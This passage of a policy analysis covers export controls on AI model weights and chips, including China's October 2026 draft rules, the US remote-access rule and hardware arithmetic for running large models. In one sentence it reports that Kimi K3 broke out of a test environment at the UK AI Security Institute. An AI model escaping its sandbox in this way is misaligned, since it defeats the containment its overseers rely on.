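The government can also justify a prior restraint by proving that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. It did not try to prove this against Bernstein. Damage from published weights fits the "irreparable" requirement well, because nobody can recall them. For the same reason, punishing a developer afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing publication. Direct and immediate damage is harder to prove, because somebody still has to misuse the model and may fail.

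Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that people will get around controls based on who the user is. It suggests assessing each model before release and limiting the riskiest to vetted researchers, which would be more practical than checking the nationality of everyone who downloads a file. But if the government made the assessment compulsory and could forbid publication, the process would need the same protections. Restrictions on research papers would need even stronger ones, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* implies in examining a proposal to classify AI research, because courts have much less doubt that a paper is speech.

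### How far the comparison holds

Opponents of controls on AI often cite encryption as a warning, but weights differ from it in ways that matter.

| | Encryption software | Gun files | Leaked hacking tools | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it from scratch? | One good programmer | One good designer | A skilled team | A few companies with thousands of chips |
| What does a user need? | An ordinary computer | A printer, other parts and ammunition | A computer and a target with the flaw | Many specialised chips for the largest models |
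| What still limits harm once it is public? | Very little | Police can seize the guns | Users can install a correction | Scarce hardware, for a time |

The clearest argument for controlling model weights is that they are expensive to produce. A programmer with a textbook could write encryption software, and Zimmermann says a retired NSA official told him that the agency had worried about this. PGP's source code would teach others how. Someone who reads a paper about GPT-4 still needs tens of millions of dollars to train a similar model. Controlling the first copy of the weights therefore withholds something that most people can't replace. The expense also makes a failure of control worse, because a thief gains much more from stolen weights than from stolen encryption software.

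This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a model that costs $78 million to train today would cost about $2.4 million in five years and $76,000 in ten. The newest models would remain expensive, but a control that covers a fixed level of ability would gradually lose its effect.

AI models are also easier to control because few companies develop them. The government can inspect a handful of large companies far more easily than it could find every programmer who understood encryption, and it can warn them before they release anything. Smaller models don't remove this advantage by themselves, since a company may still have to train a large model before it can produce a good small one. The government loses this advantage when more companies learn to train such models, or when one of them publishes its model.

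Of the advantages governments have in controlling AI models, the need for heavy hardware fades most directly as models get smaller. PGP 1.0 ran on an ordinary home computer in 1991. The largest models need dozens of data-centre chips, but people were running one of the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop within weeks of the leak. Once a small model has a dangerous ability, its users are as hard to find as PGP's were.

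Even then, delaying the spread of a model could be worth more than delaying the spread of encryption was. The US government controlled encryption so that it could keep reading foreign messages, and that benefit lasted only as long as the controls did. With a model that finds software flaws, a few months of restricted access can let defenders fix many of those flaws before attackers get the same ability, and the fixes remain useful afterwards. But they only protect people who install them. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft had published a fix.

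## What can one country control when others publish weights?

A government that keeps a model's weights in the country can deny foreigners the model's abilities only until someone publishes an equally good model. How long that takes depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, and on whether other countries let their developers publish weights.

### The gap between open and closed models

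Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models by how long an open model takes to match the level of performance a closed model first reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on hacking tasks. Thorbecke's April newspaper column, *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, gives a figure of about six months.

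These estimates cover different abilities, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. They may also understate the gap, because a developer can train an open model to do well on familiar tests without making it as good at unfamiliar work. The gap's starting date is uncertain too, since a closed model may exist for months before outsiders can test it.

Many people may be unable to run an open model that matches a closed one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 GB each, and running the model takes more memory on top of that. A company or an army can rent or buy that many chips, but most individuals can't.

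If $g$ is the gap and $d$ is the delay before a control takes effect, then the control keeps an ability from people who rely on open weights for at most

$$g - d.$$

In January 2025, the US introduced a control on closed weights, ECCN 4E091, and gave companies four months to comply. If open models trail closed ones by four months, they would have caught up with the closed models that already existed by the time companies had to comply. The control would have covered later models from the start, so it could have kept users of open weights about four months behind for as long as it lasted. That delay helps defenders fix software flaws, but it matters much less to a foreign army that plans years ahead.

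A second country's cooperation can make a control last longer. Suppose an American company trains a closed model with a dangerous ability in January, a Chinese company would publish the weights of an equivalent model in May, and a French company would do so in November. An American control alone could delay open access to the ability by four months. If China also stops its company from publishing, the delay grows to ten months.

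China's decisions matter most at present. Chinese laboratories provide nearly all current open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* The article also discusses a July 2026 Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on their most advanced models. Three months later the ministry published a proposal.

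### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. China has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the US business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

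Of the 40 new entries, 23 concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six that would ban exports and 17 that would require a licence. The bans would cover certain tools that use AI to write malicious code, and AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence. The entry on the core technology of large models would require a licence for weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient.

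A model falls under that entry if it meets any of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared these tests with the models Chinese companies had released by 20 October.

| Test | Released Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|
| At least $10^{26}$ training operations | None. The largest had used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
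| Among the global top ten in certain rankings | Depends on the ranking |

The first threshold is the same as in ECCN 4E091, but Chinese developers are unlikely to reach it soon. They are short of chips, and many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. In the formula $C = 6ND$, $N$ then counts only the active parameters. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that about 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active at a time. To reach the threshold, its developer would have to train it on

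$$D = \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 95 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.75 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or about 175 trillion. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

The parameter test therefore covers more Chinese models but is easier to avoid, because a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little. But some plan to build larger models. Alibaba said in September that it intended to develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

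The ranking test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, particular skills, number of user calls, safety, training efficiency and other measures. ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking. A fairly small model could need a licence because it is cheap to train or very popular. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the test applies at the time of export. A model could therefore need a licence one month but not the next, if better models have come out.

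Separate entries in the draft depend on a model's training data. They would ban exports of models offered as a service if the models were trained on China's "core data", and require a licence if they were trained on "important data", a broader category. (The Straits Times combines the important-data test with the size test, but both law firms treat them as separate.) Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data is at most 0.1 percent important data, if they also meet conditions such as not reproducing that data in their answers. If officials count in tokens, a developer training on 10 trillion tokens could use up to 10 billion from important data.

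### One model and four routes abroad

Suppose Moonshot trains a three-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3 but hasn't yet published it. The model would meet the parameter test, but how an export is treated would depend on how the model reaches foreign users. The ministry explained the main distinctions in answers to journalists, which the technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

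| Route | What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service run from China | The model's answers | Outside the controls |
| Weights licensed to a foreign company | The file | Licence |
| Deployment on servers abroad | The file | Licence, possibly automatic on the developer's own cloud |
| Open release | The file, to anyone who wants it | Automatic licence, then outside the controls |

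The ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who uses the model through an app or a programming interface doesn't receive the weights, so Moonshot wouldn't need a technology export licence. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export.

If Moonshot licenses the weights to a Brazilian bank, it exports the technology even if it remains the legal owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a model trained on important data could need a licence even if every document in the training set stays in China.

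Moonshot could instead put the model on servers in Brazil to give customers there faster answers. That would move the weights out of China, so the controls would apply even if no other company could open the file. The ministry offers automatic licensing for lower-risk arrangements, such as hosting a model on the developer's own cloud abroad. Z.AI already offers its models through Amazon's cloud rather than its own, so a similar arrangement for a restricted model might need an ordinary licence.

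An open release gives up far more control than any of these, but the draft makes it comparatively easy. The ministry promises to license open-source releases of AI technology automatically, approving them more or less as soon as the developer reports the export. Once the model is public, it is outside the controls. Moonshot might therefore find it easier to publish the weights than to license them to one bank. The American control also made publishing weights easier than licensing them to a single recipient.

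The Chinese draft would still require an automatic licence before publication, so officials would learn of a planned release before the weights became impossible to recall. The United States had no such step, because ECCN 4E091 let developers publish without asking anyone. An automatic licence is a weak barrier, but the government could later make approval less automatic. Akin notes that the ministry hasn't released all the details.

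The ministry also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. This is hard to reconcile with its emphasis on transfer, because the user does receive the weights. Presumably officials think that sharing a much smaller model gives away less. But developers can shrink models by quantization or distillation, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that calling a model "on-device" will be enough to exclude it.

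Like the American exclusion, the exclusion for public technology leaves it unclear whether leaked technology qualifies. The ministry says it covers technology that has entered the public domain "through open source, academic papers and other means". An unauthorised posting might count as "other means", but the ministry doesn't address this in its answers.

### What is already in force

The licence requirements are still a proposal, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way on that date. According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), companies must report who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it is expected to earn.

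Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. The rule on foreign control matters because a buyer can also get a model by buying its developer. Meta tried to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, but ChinaTalk reports that a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

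None of these cases clearly describes posting weights for everyone to download. However, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Developers seem to have read it that way. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. If that is accurate, registration delayed them by no more than six days, though the broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system ran smoothly.

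The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final text by early December. According to Akin's 20 November summary, the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both unsettled.

### What the controls are for

The ministry justifies the AI controls mainly on security grounds, saying criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. ChinaTalk sees two purposes, protecting the state and protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property, and thinks the entry on large models mainly serves the second. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, quoted in The Straits Times, called the draft "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries in which China has a growing advantage.

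Published weights reach attackers and competitors alike, but Chinese developers normally keep their training data and training code private when they publish a model. The draft's easier licensing for open releases would let them go on giving away weights while officials watched more closely any attempt to sell the methods behind them. Thorbecke also sees a strategic reason to keep publishing, because free Chinese models weaken the advantage American companies hope to get from their enormous spending on computing.

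### How Chinese developers have reacted

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights. Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company plans a smaller version and has strengthened security because of concerns about open weights and hacking.

The draft can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba had begun to withhold its best models more than a year earlier. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the change to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and attributes it to money. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and it earns more from customers who pay to use a model on its servers than from people who download it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI continued to publish their leading models in 2026, which Transpacifica took as a sign that Alibaba was following a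 company strategy rather than a government instruction.

Other developers have kept publishing weights but taken more care to limit the risk of hacking. Z.AI reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the draft. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models would soon reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

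Developers had other reasons for caution besides the draft. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. Hackers had used a DeepSeek model in the campaign that CrowdStrike described in October. In early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of the change the proposed controls caused.

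It is also unclear how long the reduction in hacking abilities would last, since anyone with the weights could try to train those abilities back in.

Under the draft, a model that is already public when the final rules take effect is outside the controls. ChinaTalk expects this to encourage developers to release models that exceed the thresholds before then. A long consultation could therefore put more powerful weights into circulation than an immediate rule would have, with less time for testing.

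### The American debate over Chinese models

Part of the US debate is whether to stop Americans from using Chinese weights. The Straits Times mentions possible US sanctions among the pressures on Chinese developers. In September, US security agencies accused six of these developers of building their models partly on answers taken from American models. Supporters of sanctions can argue that a company shouldn't profit from a model built this way, even if it gives the weights away.

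Dependence is another concern. According to Jordamøn, a March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described a loop in which free Chinese models attract developers who then become tied to Chinese cloud services. This is plausible for developers who want the newest Qwen models, which only Alibaba hosts, but less so for those who run downloaded weights on an American cloud, since they can switch models later.

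Restrictions would be costly for American companies too. Thorbecke cites an estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among companies that seek its funding and use open-source AI, about 80 percent use Chinese models. Jordamøn gives the figure as 80 percent of all US start-ups, which is a much larger claim. The narrower estimate reflects only one firm's view, but it suggests that many young companies would have to rebuild their products.

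Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July letter defending open models disagree with Anthropic's Amodei about whether open weights help or hinder security. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic competes with those models. Their arguments apply to both American and Chinese weights, so those arguments alone can't justify treating the two differently.

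The federal government's voluntary tests of new models exempt open weights. The exemption avoids burdening small developers and researchers who publish modest models. But among the most capable models, it excludes the ones that most need testing, because a developer can't withdraw open weights if a problem turns up later.

### What an American ban could enforce

A ban on Chinese weights would work best on large companies with a public presence. The US government could order Amazon to stop offering Z.AI's models and order Hugging Face, also a US company, to remove Chinese models from its site. It could also forbid federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models. Most established businesses would probably comply, because they would gain little from a secret violation and could lose customers if it were discovered.

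It would be harder to tell which American products contain Chinese weights. In March the coding company Cursor revealed that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, after users had speculated about this for some time. Until then, outsiders could only guess from the product's behaviour. Comparing the weights would be far more reliable, but an inspector would need the legal power to demand them. Removing pages labelled "Qwen" or "Kimi" from Hugging Face would miss many derivatives, because many models there have no recorded parent.

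A ban would be even harder to enforce against individuals. Many already have copies of Chinese models, and those who wanted new ones could download them from a foreign site. The ban also wouldn't apply to a hacker in another country, even one attacking an American company.

The ban could therefore make American companies less dependent on Chinese models and reduce the market for those models, but it would barely change what attackers can obtain. It might also leave defenders worse off, since Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack.

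American developers could offer a replacement by publishing stronger models. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026, but the largest American open models have been much smaller than the largest Chinese ones. In five of the seven months covered by an August report from Hugging Face, no American laboratory released an open model with 130 billion parameters or more, while the largest Chinese release in each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. These figures come from *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), an account of the report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A larger model isn't always better, but a difference this large is hard to make up with better training alone.

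### Countries that rely on other people's weights

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so what they can use depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Singapore's government has used Qwen in its AI projects, and Thorbecke describes university laboratories in poorer countries that also use it. Indian companies build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that the draft controls leave these companies uncertain about future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use, among other things.

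Download counts give a rough idea of the scale. According to Global Times, Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The Qwen figure is surprisingly high, because Jordamøn puts the family's total from 2023 to January 2026 at just over 1 billion. Half a year would have brought about three times as many downloads as all the years before. Servers that automatically fetch the same files may account for much of the increase. Even so, the Qwen team claims more than 300,000 derivative models, which suggests that many people build on its weights.

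If China stopped open releases, these users would keep the models they have. An Indian hospital that runs a Qwen model on its own computers could go on using it indefinitely, but it would not get the next version or any corrections that Alibaba would have made to the old one. The loss would be small at first and grow as closed models improved.

Users of hosted models, by contrast, get improvements at once but can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June. China's draft leaves hosted services outside the export controls, so a company in Jakarta could use a restricted Chinese model without waiting for a licence. But the company would have to send its data to the provider, and either the provider or the Chinese government could later cut it off.

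How much a country would lose also depends on the size of the models it uses. Alibaba says it will keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", most of which will fall well below two trillion parameters, though the ranking test might still cover a very popular one. A school or small business that can afford only one or two chips couldn't run the largest models anyway. The users with the most to lose are governments and large companies that have their own data centres but can't train a model of that quality themselves.

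China may also use access to reward its partners. The Commerce Ministry promises extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China supports. If China later tightened its licences for open releases, members might get weights that other countries couldn't, though any member could then pass them on.

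## Can control of chips make up for lost control of weights?

A government that can't stop model weights from being copied may still be able to control the chips needed to run them. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but very few companies can make the chips. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Nvidia designs essentially all frontier chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent.

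This argument works well for large models with many users. Whether it also works for a single stolen copy depends on how many chips that copy needs.

### How much memory a running model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the chips' own memory, along with some other data. Epoch AI adds up three items:

$$\text{memory} = \text{weights} + \text{cache} + \text{overhead}.$$

The cache of intermediate results saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. It grows with the length of the text, and each conversation needs its own cache. The overhead is memory used by the software that operates the chip, which Epoch puts at about 2 GB per card.

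Take LLaMA-65B at 4 bits per weight. Epoch assumes 0.54 bytes per weight for files of this kind, so the weights take up about 35 GB. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache needs

$$2 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 2.6\ \text{MB per token},$$

or 5.4 GB for the 2,048 tokens the model can handle at once. The total is about 45 GB with overhead, which fits on two gaming cards with 24 GB each. A single card is enough only if the user stores the weights at 2 or 3 bits, which costs more quality, or accepts slow answers by keeping some of them in the computer's ordinary memory.

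At 8 bits per weight, the 2,000 GB of the two-trillion-parameter model fill 25 chips of 80 GB with nothing to spare. After overhead, each chip has about 78 GB to spare for the model. Epoch estimates that the cache takes 15 GiB, or about 16 GB, when a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens. If the same figure holds for this larger model, the number of chips needed for $n$ simultaneous conversations is

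$$\frac{2{,}000 + 16n}{78}.$$

| Simultaneous conversations | Chips of 80 GB |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 100 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 231 |
| 10,000 | 2,077 |

These numbers are rough. Developers have found ways to shrink the cache, so a newer model might need fewer chips, while a busy service might need more to answer fast enough. But a small installation needs most of its chips to store the weights, while a large one needs most of them to serve users. At the $1.50 an hour that one early LLaMA user paid for an A100, the first 26 chips would cost $39 an hour.

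### Models that use only part of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights for each token, so it needs about a twenty-fifth of the computation that the full network would. Its memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way, because each token can use different weights and all of them have to be available. At 8 bits per weight, the weights alone fill 31 chips, and conversations need additional memory.

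The owner could leave the idle weights on a disk and load them when needed, but loading 95 GB at 5 GB per second would take 19 seconds. If every token needed a completely new set of weights, a 1,000-token answer would take more than five hours.

*The LLM Time Machine*, a personal website about running models at home, describes partly active models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as using more memory to gain speed. It reports that Qwen 3.6 27B, which uses all its weights for every token, did better on benchmarks than several partly active models, including one with 80 billion weights, but ran the slowest. Epoch AI likewise notes that partly active models do worse than ordinary models of the same total size. Partly active models therefore need more memory for a given level of ability, but they make slower hardware more useful, as long as it has plenty of memory.

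### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 2023 BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" based in China. On 31 May 2026 it repeated that the rule covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Tolomia, Quartz, 2026). But Chinese companies apparently could still rent time on chips owned by others. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres built to sell computing power to China.

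The rule that BIS announced on 15 November is aimed at this business, and it also repealed the unused control on closed weights. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to customers covered by the rule. The customers covered are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved.

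Chip sellers must now ask a foreign data centre how it screens its clients and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those clients. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

A data-centre operator also needs a licence to take on Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it bought its chips lawfully, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

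Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a company in the listed countries. An operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts together "linked data centers" that share resources and work as a single whole. However, the rule doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

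The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers diversion especially likely there. Recipients based in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved parties.

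### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule, given BIS's earlier advice on cloud services and its lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act.

The rule looks strongest for new shipments, because the chip crosses a border and BIS has long based export licensing decisions on what the buyer will do with the item. BIS's position is weaker when a chip has been in Malaysia for two years and the operator changes tenants. BIS calls that change a "transfer (in-country)", although the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences are meant to lift.

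BIS now says that the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rule always covered a data centre in which a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban could have existed for three years without the industry noticing.

Foreign operators may comply even if they think they could win in court. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), existing operators that don't get a licence risk future export restrictions. A data centre that needs new American chips every year or two therefore has good reason not to challenge the rule.

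### What 12 million TPP can do

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is $1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$. The threshold is then

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758\ \text{chips}.$$

BIS doesn't give the figure in chips, but National Law Review has made the same conversion for several products.

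| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is low for the data centre business. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. But the threshold is generous for somebody who only wants to run a copied model. One copy of the two-trillion-parameter model needs 26 chips with 80 GB of memory each, so 758 such chips can hold 29 copies. If the renter kept a single copy and used the remaining memory for conversations, the same chips could hold about 3,600 conversations at once.

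TPP is also a measure of speed, but the main obstacle to running a large model is memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. A renter who switched to the H200 would have 76 percent more memory for models and users without getting any closer to the threshold.

The same chips would be too slow to train the largest models. At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP comes to $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. If the chips reach 40 percent of that in practice, or $3 \times 10^{17}$, they could repeat the final training run of LLaMA-65B in 21 days. The largest Chinese training run known in October 2026, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, would take them more than two years. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take more than ten years, and the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished.

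Fine-tuning an existing model remains easy, though. Training Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on another billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly half an hour at the same speed.

Limits of this size therefore slow the training of new frontier models and the operation of popular services, but they don't prevent anyone from keeping a model or using it on a small scale. Small-scale use can still be serious. One of Vapor Panda's intrusions in October used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Four servers with eight H100 chips each could process that much text with a model that has 95 billion active weights in about six hours. A Chinese company could rent those four servers abroad without passing the threshold, provided it wasn't the data centre's main customer. Neither condition would apply to a criminal gang based in a country that isn't on the list.

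Splitting the work among separate data centres also helps companies that only run a model more than those that train one. In training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is the sort of link that BIS counts. A company that only wants to answer questions can put an independent copy of the model in each of five data centres. BIS might still call the data centres linked if one system distributed customers among them, but otherwise the company would have a plausible case for counting each one separately.

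### When do gaming cards catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It included models of up to 28 billion weights for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, with each weight stored in 4 bits. It then drew trend lines through the best of these small models and through the best models of any kind, and measured the average time gap between the two lines.

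| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, ratings by users | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on user ratings. Epoch warns that developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag could be longer than measured. The estimate is also for texts of about 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs a larger cache, which would leave room on the same RTX 5090 for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion.

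Epoch's data end in August 2025, and it doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison since. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) suggests that small installations have kept improving. It compares the best open models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, their score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but nothing shows that a score of 40 means twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The newer model also fits only because most of its weights are stored at about 2 bits each, so the copy on the laptop may be worse than its score implies.

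If the lag of 6 to 12 months still held and also applied to hacking, a model as good at hacking as the Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 would run on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. It will probably take longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model of any size 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking, and a model small enough for one card will normally be weaker than that model.

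The most serious objection to relying on chips is that a threshold in TPP stays fixed while developers learn to get the same ability from less hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. If hardware needs fell by a factor of 5 a year, matching a model that needs 26 chips today would take about 5 chips next year and about one the year after. But price is an imperfect guide to the number of chips needed, because better chips and competition between providers also lower it.

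Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in the cost of running AI models. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while hardware costs fell about 30 percent a year. Hardware would have roughly halved the cost over those two years. The remaining factor of about 140 must have come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

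Chip controls still delay wide access to new abilities, because those abilities appear first in large models. Security teams can use the delay to fix software flaws. Large operations will also need many chips, however small the models become. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, so anyone serving millions of people still has to compete for hardware.

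The threshold will become less strict unless BIS lowers it. In November Epoch calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

Chips are easier to track than files, but people do smuggle them. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that, according to Gomes, had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for about 200 copies of the two-trillion-parameter model.

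The total is probably much larger. Epoch reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap isn't proof, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia has since said its data centres will have to disclose the chips they import and the power they use.

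Three billion dollars would buy about 100,000 chips at the same price. That is a lot of hardware for running models, but Broadcom alone shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026. Smugglers can hardly supply a country's AI industry on the scale that its competitors buy openly, but they can easily supply a military laboratory or criminal group that has a leaked model and needs a few dozen chips.

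Chips designed in China are another way around the controls. The November rule is meant to keep foreign factories from making them by requiring a licence to supply certain advanced chips whose designer BIS hasn't approved or authorised. Holland & Knight expects this to disrupt designers in friendly countries too, notably Israel. The rule affects factories inside China much less.

Chinese developers are still short of chips, which is a good reason to think that export controls have slowed their training. Slower chips are less of a handicap for running a finished model. A model with two trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would fit in the memory of 25 H100s or 32 Chinese-made chips with 64 GB each. If the Chinese chips were much slower, the model would still run but would take longer to answer.

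The US government also allows some sales to China. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) permits licensed exports of certain chips if shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers. The buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. A policy like this may make sense commercially, but a few dozen lawfully sold chips would run a leaked model just as well as smuggled ones would.

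### Putting the controls inside the chip

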